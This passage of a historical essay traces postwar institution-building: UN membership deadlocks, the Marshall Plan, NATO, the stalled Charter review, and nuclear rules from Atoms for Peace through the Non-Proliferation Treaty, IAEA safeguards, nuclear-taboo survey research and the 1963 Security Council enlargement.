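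The Soviet delegate Jacob Malik vetoed the UN membership applications of Libya, Japan, Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos in September 1952, which brought the Soviet total to 55 vetoes. TIME's *United Nations Five More Nyets* describes the deal he offered instead, which the Council refused. Moscow would have stopped blocking Austria, Italy, Ireland and other applicants if the Council had also accepted Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Mongolia.

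By 1955 US State Department officials worried that most other members would resent any country that seemed to block a general solution. In December the Assembly asked the Council to consider eighteen applicants, leaving out divided countries such as Korea and Vietnam. On 13 December, according to a UN Photo caption, the Soviet Union cast fifteen vetoes and China cast one. China's veto kept out Mongolia. The next day the Soviet Union gave up on Mongolia for the time being, and sixteen applicants got in, while Mongolia and Japan had to wait. The Assembly's vote was 56 to none, with one abstention (United Nations, 1955). Governments had broken the deadlock without amending the Charter, by using the kind of package deal that the Court had advised against.

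### Aid and an alliance

In March 1947, after Britain said it could no longer support Greece and Turkey, Truman asked Congress for $400 million to help both countries resist communism. This policy became known as the Truman Doctrine. On 5 June his secretary of state, George Marshall, offered aid to all of Europe if its governments drew up a joint plan. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, came to Paris to discuss the offer but walked out on 2 July, and Moscow then made Poland and Czechoslovakia stay away.

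In April 1948 Congress authorised $5.3 billion for the first year of the Marshall Plan. By 1952 the total had reached about $13 billion, a little over 1 per cent of American output a year. Britain received about $3.2 billion and France $2.7 billion. Most of the aid consisted of goods. When a French firm ordered an American machine, the American government paid the manufacturer in dollars and the firm paid the French government in francs. The francs went into a special fund, which the French government could spend on purposes the Americans approved, such as rebuilding power stations.

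The Bretton Woods institutions played little part in Europe's recovery. In 1947 the World Bank lent $497 million to France, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg, a small fraction of what Europe needed. In April 1948 the International Monetary Fund decided that countries receiving Marshall aid should ask it for dollars only in exceptional cases. In 1950 the aid recipients set up a European Payments Union, with $350 million of American money, to settle debts among themselves. Countries in surplus had to give the others automatic credit up to a limit. Keynes had proposed a worldwide clearing union on the same principle. The United States had rejected that plan, but it supported the principle in Europe, where other countries would hold most of the surpluses.

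Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty on 4 April 1949. They agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each promised only to take "such action as it deems necessary", because American senators did not want the treaty to commit the country to war without a vote in Congress. The treaty rests on Article 51 of the Charter, the self-defence clause, and repeats its duty to report to the Security Council. At first the allies had little military force to back the promise. In 1951, after the outbreak of war in Korea had made an attack on Western Europe seem more likely, Truman sent four more divisions there and Dwight Eisenhower took up a joint command.

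### Korea and Uniting for Peace

When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, the Soviet delegate had been boycotting the Security Council since January over who held China's seat. On 27 June the Council recommended that members help South Korea. The recommendation passed with exactly the seven votes it needed, with Yugoslavia against and Egypt and India not voting. The Council could only recommend action because it had no forces to call on. It then asked the United States to name a commander, and sixteen countries eventually sent combat troops.

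The Soviet delegate returned in August and could block anything further, so the Americans turned to the General Assembly. On 3 November 1950 the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5, with two abstentions. Under it, if a veto stopped the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly could take up the matter and recommend collective measures, including armed force against a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any seven Council members, or a majority of all UN members, could call an emergency session within 24 hours. Calling a session was procedural, so no permanent member could veto it.

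The resolution relied on the Charter giving the Council only "primary" responsibility. The Soviet Union considered the resolution illegal, because the Charter requires the Assembly to refer any question needing action to the Council. Supporters answered that the Assembly would only make recommendations, which each government could decide whether to follow. In February 1951 the Assembly found that China had committed aggression in Korea, and in May it recommended an arms embargo against China.

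The Assembly also asked each member to keep trained units ready for UN service, as the United Nations digest notes, but few governments set any aside. A companion resolution urged the Council to revive the plans for Article 43, but the Council never considered it. Uniting for Peace therefore gave a majority of members a way around the veto but did not give the UN an army. The procedure suited the United States as long as it could count on two thirds of the votes in the sixty-member Assembly.

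### Design or improvisation

In *World order*, an online essay for Engelsberg Ideas, the historian Daniel Sargent argues that the postwar order followed no blueprint. Wartime planners had imagined global institutions, but by 1949 a hierarchy had emerged in one part of a divided world, with the United States giving its allies protection, money and trade concessions. Sargent argues that Truman won votes for this by convincing Americans that they had to confront communism. Before that, the United States had cut off wartime aid to its allies within weeks of Japan's surrender and set tough terms for its loan to Britain.

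Votes in Congress offer one way to test the political part of this argument.

| Commitment | Amount | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund and Bank, 1945 | $5.9 billion | 61–16 | 345–18 |
| UN Charter, 1945 | Not fixed | 89–2 | No vote needed |
| Loan to Britain, 1946 | $3.75 billion | 46–34 | 219–155 |
| Greece and Turkey, 1947 | $0.4 billion | 67–23 | 287–107 |
| Marshall Plan, 1948 | $5.3 billion in the first year | 69–17 | 329–74 |
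| North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | Not fixed | 82–13 | No vote needed |

Two Senate votes are good evidence for Sargent's argument. The British loan got 58 per cent of the votes cast in a Senate that Truman's party controlled, and even then some members voted for it because they feared the Soviet Union. Two years later the Marshall Plan, which consisted mostly of gifts, got 80 per cent in a Senate with a Republican majority, less than three weeks after communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia.

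The votes of 1945 fit his argument less well. Before most Americans thought of the Soviet Union as an enemy, Congress promised the Fund and the Bank $5.9 billion, by larger majorities in the House than it later gave the Marshall Plan. Much of that money was a guarantee that the United States might never have to pay, since only a fifth of the Bank's capital was due at the start. But from 1943 the United States also gave about $2.7 billion to a UN relief agency that fed people in Poland, Yugoslavia and Soviet Ukraine. The war itself had made Americans willing to pay for institutions abroad. That willingness was fading by 1946, and fear of the Soviet Union then gave them another reason to spend.

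Others think that later policy worked through the institutions designed during the war. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry, for example, emphasises how such institutions made American power more acceptable to weaker states. Cases where the United States used a wartime body or rule when acting alone would have been easier support this view. In Korea, it could have relied on the right of self-defence, but it went to the Security Council. Truman ordered air and naval support for the South before the Council recommended help, but the Council's endorsement made it easier for other countries to join. The North Atlantic Treaty took its legal basis from the UN Charter. When Western Europe's currencies became convertible for foreigners at the end of 1958, governments returned to the rules written in 1944 rather than negotiating new ones.

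The Marshall Plan is the best evidence against this view. Congress had already approved two international lenders, but the administration largely bypassed them and created a new American agency to run the aid.

Sargent's claim that the order was improvised is weaker than his claim about what made it politically possible. Although Washington was improvising, London had partly prepared for this outcome. The Foreign Office's wartime plans had already included a Western European alliance, and in March 1948 Jebb himself took part in the secret Pentagon talks that led to the Atlantic alliance.

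Without the Cold War, the civil aviation organisation would almost certainly have survived, since airlines needed common standards and the Soviet Union was not a member. The UN would probably have survived too, because the Senate had approved it almost unanimously and no great power wanted to leave. The Fund and the Bank would have existed, but with fewer American grants the Fund might have run short of dollars and had to declare them scarce, which Congress might not have accepted. The tariff agreement of 1947 is harder to judge. Its parties would still have wanted access to the American market, but the United States might have tolerated less European discrimination against its exports. The Atlantic alliance is the one major body that is very hard to imagine without the Soviet threat. It has nevertheless outlived the Soviet Union by more than thirty years, so what an institution needs at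 its founding can differ from what later keeps it going.

### The review conference that nobody held

Ten years after San Francisco, governments had a chance to reconsider the Charter. Finkelstein (1955) explains that smaller states had obtained the special clause on review because they feared that the great powers would dominate the organisation. *Momentum Finally to Change the UN Charter*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, quotes Dulles, by then secretary of state, as saying that the San Francisco conference could not have secured acceptance of the Charter without the prospect of a review. The article, which supports a review today, overstates the bargain when it describes the review conference as a promise, because the Charter guaranteed only a vote on whether to hold one.

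The American government wanted the Assembly to decide in principle to hold a Charter review conference and leave the date open, though it ruled out 1956, an election year. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* states that the United States had no firm positions on what to change and did not want to rewrite the Charter. Officials hoped that world opinion might push the Soviet Union to ratify a few amendments. Other governments showed little enthusiasm. Most blamed the UN's weakness on its members' policies more than on its rules, and few wanted new duties.

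Britain and France were the strongest opponents of a review outside the Soviet bloc. British diplomats in every member country had instructions to discourage talk of one, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations*. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* shows that the United States tried to remove the phrase "at an appropriate time" from a British draft because it might suggest indefinite postponement, but the phrase stayed in.

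On 21 November 1955 the Assembly decided, by 43 votes to 6 with nine abstentions, to hold a conference to review the Charter at an appropriate time. The record of the United Nations' *547th Plenary Meeting* (1955) shows how little the supporters had agreed on. India's delegate, Krishna Menon, pointed out that the appropriate time could be in six months or in a hundred years. Bolivia voted in favour, but its delegate thought a review would be possible only after the Cold War had ended, and said the veto had kept the great powers from walking out. The Soviet delegate said the Charter was fully adequate as it stood and that his country would boycott the preparatory committee. The Security Council, where no veto applied to this question, then concurred by nine votes to one, with one abstention (United Nations, *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)*, 1955).

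By April 1957 the committee preparing a conference to review the UN Charter had still not met, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1957). Another minister said that the Soviet veto could frustrate any conference, since Moscow could refuse to ratify the results (Hansard, 1959). The General Assembly kept postponing a decision on the date. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) records that the committee met for two days in September 1967 and recommended that it be kept "in being". The review conference has never been held.

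The review clause could make governments vote on whether to reopen the Charter, but it could not loosen the constraints on changing it (Soifer's permissive condition), and hardly anyone had a draft ready (the productive condition). Still, the American hope about pressure was reasonable. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council, using the ordinary amendment procedure the British had suggested as an alternative. The Soviet Union and France voted against the change but ratified it within two years. Modest reform was possible without a conference once many more states had joined the UN and wanted it.

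### When the window opened and closed

The window for agreeing on a set of rules was open as long as the governments whose consent it required were willing to bargain and a workable text might still have satisfied them all. It closed when at least one of them would no longer accept anything the others could offer. The dates differ considerably from one set of rules to another.

| Subject | Opened | Closed | Another possible closing date |
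|---|---|---|---|
| Security | October 1943 | July 1947 | June 1945, signing of the Charter |
| Money | February 1942 | December 1945 | August 1947, sterling crisis |
| Atomic energy | August 1945 | June 1946 | June 1948, Soviet veto |

The window for agreement on security opened with the four powers' Moscow declaration. Bargaining over the voting rules ended when the delegates signed the Charter, but in June 1947 the Council was still provisionally adopting articles of the Military Staff Committee's draft on armed forces. July 1947 is the best closing date, because Molotov left the Marshall talks on 2 July and the Council gave up on the forces on 15 July. The Atlantic alliance does not extend the window, because its founders didn't need Soviet consent.

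Serious bargaining over monetary rules began with the lend-lease agreement of February 1942, in which Britain promised to work with the United States on removing trade discrimination in return for wartime aid. It ended when the International Monetary Fund's Articles took effect. The Articles gave the United States a veto over amendments, and members did not adopt the first amendment until 1969. The sterling crisis of 1947 delayed the use of the rules but did not lead to their renegotiation. Trade negotiations continued until Truman abandoned the Havana Charter at the end of 1950, so the bargaining over money and the bargaining over trade should be dated separately.

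The window for agreement was shortest for atomic energy. It opened only after Hiroshima, because no government had taken up Bohr's idea of earlier talks. It closed with Gromyko's reply to Baruch, because neither side later moved far enough on whether controls or disarmament should come first. The votes of 1946 and 1948 only confirmed the deadlock. If Stalin had decided by August 1945 that he would accept nothing less than his own bomb, agreement was never possible, even though Washington was open to it.

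On these dates, all three windows were open together only from August to December 1945, when the American government had no detailed plan for atomic control.

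## Nuclear rules that came later, 1953–1996

The chance to put atomic energy under international ownership had passed by the summer of 1946. Most of the nuclear rules that governments have kept came between 1953 and 1996, and they require much less. Countries own their uranium and run their own reactors, and inspectors check their accounts of nuclear material.

### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other bomb material to an international agency, which would make it available to other countries for electricity, medicine and farming. No country would have to disarm, and each would risk only the material it handed over. Eisenhower noted in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

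Molotov warned Dulles in 1954 that the plan would spread the means of making bombs, because power reactors also produce plutonium. Moscow joined anyway, and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took effect in July 1957. The Agency's Board of Governors decides most questions by majority, so no country has a veto. If the Board finds that a country has broken its inspection agreement, it reports this to the Security Council, where the permanent members can veto any punishment. The statute did not include Baruch's demand for punishment without a veto.

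The bank of nuclear material never amounted to much, because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully but accepted no inspections, and in 1974 it exploded a device made with the reactor's plutonium. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) says that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, but also credits it with many important parts of the present system for preventing that spread.

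### The missile crisis and the test ban

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy blockaded the island, and after thirteen days Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Messages between the two leaders had taken hours to encode, send and translate, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline".

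Talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1958 and stalled over inspection. Instruments of the time could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites, and the Soviet government offered three. In July 1963 the negotiators left out underground tests and finished in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The Soviet Union therefore did not have to reveal its plants, which the survey Baruch wanted would have required.

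The crisis made both leaders more willing to sign, but they could also work from a draft partial ban that Britain and the United States had proposed in August 1962, two months before the crisis. Public anger about radioactive fallout was growing too, so a similar treaty might have come within a few years anyway. France and China refused to join. The treaty did more for public health than for arms control, since governments carried out more tests after 1963 than before, but nearly all of the later ones were underground.

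The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missile launchers and missile defences in 1972, and relied on satellites to check compliance. The Soviet Union did not accept extensive inspections of its missile bases until 1987, more than forty years after Baruch had asked for inspectors, when it signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles. Another treaty, in 1991, cut the long-range arsenals.

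### The bargain of 1968

The idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons also predated the crisis. Ireland had been proposing one since 1958, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in 1961. China's first test, in October 1964, made the problem more urgent. The main obstacle was a joint nuclear fleet that the United States had been considering for its NATO allies, because the Soviet Union would not sign anything that gave West Germany a share in the control of nuclear weapons. The Americans dropped the plan, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty.

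Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. That condition was missing in 1946, when only the United States had bombs. But the treaty also demanded a smaller sacrifice, because it let both superpowers keep their weapons, whereas Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to stop before it had any. Most of the treaty's immediate restrictions fell on other countries, so what those countries received in return mattered a great deal.

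The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. The first six of its eleven articles contain most of the bargain.

| Article | Who is bound | Duty or right |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to make them |
| II | All other members | Not to receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons |
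| III | Mainly the other members | To accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material; exporters must require safeguards too |
| IV | All members | A right to peaceful nuclear energy, and a duty to help one another develop it |
| V | Nuclear-weapon states | To share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for example in digging canals |
| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |

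Article V, which covers peaceful nuclear explosions, has no practical effect because such explosions proved unworkable. Article VII protects the right to form regional zones free of nuclear weapons; Latin American governments had already agreed on one in 1967. Article VIII provides for review conferences and makes the treaty very hard to amend, since every nuclear-weapon state in it must ratify any amendment. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are the five that now hold permanent seats on the Security Council. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Article XI covers the languages and storage of the text.

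The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines the duty not to acquire nuclear weapons more precisely than the duty to negotiate disarmament. Inspectors can check whether Sweden has moved any plutonium, but Article VI sets no deadline and no exact test for whether a government is negotiating in good faith. Non-nuclear members have complained about this at most review conferences, with reason, since the superpowers' arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s.

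### How safeguards work

Safeguards resemble an audit. A plant declares how much nuclear material it holds, and inspectors measure samples, read the records, put seals on containers and install cameras. At intervals they close the books and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

$$\text{MUF}=(\text{opening stock}+\text{receipts})-(\text{shipments}+\text{closing stock}).$$

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 70 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If the inspectors find 88 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for.

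Whether 2 kg is alarming depends on how much a bomb needs. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium it is 8 kg, so the plant in the example is missing a quarter of a significant quantity. For uranium the Agency counts only the isotope uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and 75 kg in less enriched uranium.

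Typical reactor fuel is 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. The third column of the table converts the Agency's figures into the weight someone would have to remove, assuming that fresh fuel is 4 per cent uranium-235 and spent fuel is 1 per cent plutonium.

| Material | Significant quantity | Weight to remove | Time to make bomb parts |
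|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Weapons-grade uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 28 kg | 7–10 days |
| Spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 800 kg | 1–3 months |
| Fresh reactor fuel | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1,875 kg | 3–12 months |

The times apply to a country that has already built and tested everything else it needs. They are the reason inspectors visit a store of plutonium much more often than a store of fresh fuel. A power station is fairly easy to check because inspectors can count its fuel, which comes in numbered assemblies that weigh hundreds of kilograms each.

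Plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder are much harder to monitor. A plant that processed 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1 per cent would have an error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors balanced the accounts every month, the monthly throughput would be 667 kg and the error would fall to about 7 kg. But someone could remove 0.7 kg a month, far less than that error, and have more than a significant quantity after a year. Cameras, seals and continuous measurement reduce the risk of missing such a loss but do not eliminate it.

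Critics also think the significant quantity is set too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the common understanding that it is enough for one bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki, which used about 6 kg of plutonium. Later designs need less. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. A plant that cannot reliably account for 8 kg cannot reliably account for 1 kg either, so adopting the smaller figure would mean admitting that some plants cannot be safeguarded effectively. That may well be true, but the Agency's members have never wanted to close those plants.

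### Iraq and the stronger inspections

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and the Agency regularly inspected its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly with electromagnetic separators of a kind the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. Some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. They also learned that Iraq, after invading Kuwait, had planned to take the highly enriched fuel from its inspected reactors and make one bomb quickly.

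The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had worried most about diversion from plants under inspection. In Iraq, the declared material had been almost entirely in order, and the greater danger came from undeclared plants. The Agency could already request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so and had no intelligence about where to look.

In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began a reform that it called Programme 93+2 because its staff hoped to finish in two years, before states decided whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the IAEA, the first part used legal powers it already had, while the second needed each state's consent and led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts the protocol reports on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on factories that make equipment such as centrifuges.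 Inspectors may visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium.

If the inspectors then find no sign of diversion or of hidden material or activity, the Agency can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then reduce routine inspections at some plants, which gives governments a reason to sign. Most countries have signed, but the protocol is voluntary, and a government with something to hide can decline it or stop applying it.

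### Extension and the full test ban

The negotiators of 1968 could not agree to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, because West Germany, Italy and others did not want to give up the nuclear option forever. Article X therefore required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority of members could make that decision for everyone, with no veto or new round of ratifications.

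The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 1995 to decide how long to extend it. Canada collected more than a hundred signatures for indefinite extension, so everyone knew a majority existed, and the conference adopted it without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted a set of disarmament principles, including a complete test ban by 1996, and the conference called for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Many non-nuclear states had wanted shorter extensions so that they could keep asking for more concessions. They gave up most of their leverage by agreeing to an indefinite one, and the Middle East zone was never created.

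Governments could put off the UN Charter's review conference until an "appropriate time" because the Charter would continue whatever they did. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, had to choose, and the existing text was the option most of them could accept.

The test ban did arrive on time. India blocked it at the disarmament conference in Geneva, where every member had to agree, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States, have not. A worldwide network of sensors for detecting tests operates anyway. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and over the next two decades only North Korea did, so the ban has achieved much of its purpose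 as a norm without taking legal effect.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963 Kennedy warned that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal, which leaves nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban at the time, so he had a reason to choose an alarming number. Even so, hardly anyone in the early 1960s expected that only nine countries would have nuclear weapons sixty years later.

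Most governments never tried to build nuclear weapons. Perhaps thirty have seriously explored the idea, and many of those dropped it. Sweden had the skills and a design programme, but by the late 1960s its politicians had decided that a bomb would make the country less safe. Argentina and Brazil gave up their rival programmes around 1990, after civilians had replaced military rulers, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only later.

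Technical difficulty only partly explains which countries built nuclear weapons. It helped stop Libya, which bought equipment and bomb designs from a Pakistani network but could not make much use of them. But Pakistan and North Korea built weapons despite being poor, while Japan and Germany did not, although they could have done so easily.

American protection and pressure mattered most for countries that could build nuclear weapons and feared attack. West Germany had American troops and nuclear weapons on its soil. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s and stopped the key part of it after Washington warned that the alliance was at risk. Taiwan stopped twice under American pressure. The same methods failed with Pakistan, partly because the United States stopped pressing in the 1980s, when it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

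The treaty's effect is difficult to isolate because joining was voluntary. A low rate of cheating among members may show only that countries with no interest in the bomb were willing to promise not to build one. Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa built their weapons outside the treaty. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb three years later. But South Korea and Taiwan were already members when the United States made them stop pursuing weapons, and their promises and inspections made the American demands easier to justify. Once countries such as Argentina and Brazil had joined, the treaty also gave them some assurance about their neighbours. Without it there would probably be a few more nuclear states today, though not 25.

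### Taboo or prudence

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence cannot fully explain why governments have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Nuclear powers also held back against enemies that could not retaliate in kind, as the United States did in Vietnam and against Iraq in 1991. She finds in American records that in 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles saw the special horror of atomic weapons as an obstacle to remove, whereas by 1991 officials largely took non-use for granted. On her account, the taboo keeps leaders from seriously considering nuclear weapons, so they do not get as far as calculating the consequences.

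Other scholars think calculation is enough to explain why nuclear weapons were not used. North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese allies and offered few targets suited to a nuclear weapon. In 1991 conventional bombing was working against Iraq. A leader might also fear losing allies or setting a precedent that others would later follow against his own country. The length of the record does not settle the matter, because if the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent every year, the probability of eighty years without it would still have been about 45 per cent. During the missile crisis, the officers of a Soviet submarine reportedly argued about firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

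Survey experiments can test the public's part of the explanation. For *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was developing nuclear weapons. When conventional and nuclear strikes were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. People who still objected mostly feared setting a precedent. If the public had a taboo in Tannenwald's sense, military usefulness should have mattered much less.

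*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) then recreated Truman's 1945 choice in a survey. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* adds that the imagined war had already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president could invade, which would kill about 20,000 more, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. The type of bomb varied between groups of respondents.

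Sagan and Valentino report in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* that 56 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion. When the strike was conventional and equally deadly, 67 per cent preferred it. The 11-point difference roughly measures how much the word "nuclear" itself put people off. Fewer than half preferred the nuclear strike when it was expected to kill 2 million, but The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* notes that about 59 per cent would have backed a president who ordered either nuclear strike. That 59 per cent partly reflects deference to a president in wartime.

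Ordinary polls had suggested a larger change. Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings in August 1945, but only 46 per cent thought them right in 2015. Respondents to those polls did not have to choose between foreign civilians and American soldiers. Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery, who re-examined the Iran experiment, found more support for the laws of war. UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran* reports that over 80 per cent of their respondents agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. People who hold that principle can still abandon it when a story includes a strong enough reason.

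A later test found lower support. In the autumn of 2024, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*) gave 2,957 American adults versions of the Iran story that varied the number of soldiers at risk. With 100,000 expected Iranian deaths, support for the nuclear strike rose from 14 per cent when the story gave no number of American deaths to 50 per cent when it gave 40,000. With 2 million expected Iranian deaths, it rose from 15 to 36 per cent. In 2015 a threat to 20,000 soldiers had been enough for a majority to support the strike. Attitudes may have changed, but the 2024 sample came from a paid online panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

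The 2024 participants responded strongly to American deaths but only weakly to Iranian ones. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike to save just 100 soldiers. Slovic and colleagues also asked about eight attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who held five or more of these attitudes were almost five times as likely to choose the nuclear strike as people who held one or none. These results are hard to reconcile with a rule that everyone has absorbed, although most participants still chose the ground war in nearly every version.

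Americans are not unusual in this. Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks*, extended the work to Britain, France and Israel and found that support for nuclear use falls as expected civilian deaths rise. In experiments in the United States and India, which their author describes in Lawfare, 37 to 54 per cent of participants supported nuclear use even by a foreign country. The targets in those scenarios had no nuclear weapons, so the answers show little about how far fear of retaliation restrains people.

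The surveys also leave out the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, criticises the survey research for resting on a weak theory of why states refrain from using them. Tannenwald's best evidence is about presidents, officers and diplomats, who may follow rules that the public does not share. A president in a real crisis would hear from allies and generals as well as voters. Still, the experiments suggest that a strict public taboo is unlikely. They fit better with a habit of restraint based on fear of retaliation, worry about precedent and the absence, so far, of a war in which a nuclear-armed leader saw a clear use for the weapons.

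## How the institutions adapted, 1955–2008

Governments wrote new nuclear rules in the 1960s, but the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the tariff agreement of 1947 still worked from founding texts written for about fifty countries, fixed exchange rates and an economically dominant United States. By 2008 the UN had 192 members and the Fund 185, the largest currencies floated, and the World Trade Organization, which had its own appeal judges, had taken over the tariff agreement. Governments made some of these changes by amending the founding texts and others without amending them.

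### A Security Council for 114 members

Seventeen countries joined the UN in 1960 alone, sixteen of them African. In a message printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965), President Lyndon Johnson counted 13 African and Asian members out of 51 in 1945, and 61 out of 114 twenty years later. Yet these countries held only two of the six elected seats on the Security Council and shared a third with Eastern Europe. Competition was so strong that countries sometimes split a two-year term. About one UN member in five sat on the Council in 1945, compared with one in ten by 1965. Political scientists call this drift, meaning that the rules stay the same but their effect changes because the world around them has changed.

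On 17 December 1963 the General Assembly voted by 97 to 11, with four abstentions, to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15 and raise the required majority from seven votes to nine. China, whose seat the government in Taiwan still held, was the only permanent member to vote in favour. The United States and Britain abstained. All five nevertheless ratified the amendment. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* shows that the Soviet Union ratified first, in February 1965, and the United States last, on 31 August, the day the amendment took effect.

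The permanent members gave up little by ratifying, since they kept their seats and their vetoes, as Johnson assured the Senate. Refusing would have offended more than half the membership when Washington and Moscow were both courting the new states. The Soviet Union had long opposed amending the Charter while Taiwan held China's seat. It still held that Taiwan's ratification had no legal force, but it noted that Beijing did not object to the enlargement. If Moscow or Beijing had pressed the point, the amendment would have lacked the ratification of one permanent member.

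| Decision | Who could block it with 11 members | Who can block it with 15 members |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Any 5 members | Any 7 members |
| Peaceful settlement, no permanent member a party | Any 1 permanent member, or 5 elected members | Any 1 permanent member, or 7 elected members |
| Peaceful settlement, one permanent member a party | Any 1 of the other 4 permanent members, or 4 elected members | Any 1 of the other 4 permanent members, or 6 elected members |
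| Sanctions or force | Any 1 permanent member, or 5 elected members | Any 1 permanent member, or 7 elected members |

To pass a resolution, the five permanent members once needed the votes of two elected members, and they now need four. The Assembly also reserved five of the ten elected seats for Africa and Asia and two for Latin America. Those seven members can defeat any resolution by withholding their votes, even if all five permanent members support it. By 1970, when the United States cast its first veto, it needed six other members, up from four, to defeat a proposal by withholding votes, and the membership had become less friendly to it.

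On Shapley and Shubik's measure, though, the balance hardly moved. An elected member now decides the outcome only by arriving ninth, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected ones, so its share of the voting power is

$$\frac{\binom{9}{3}\times 8!\times 6!}{15!}=\frac{4}{2145},$$

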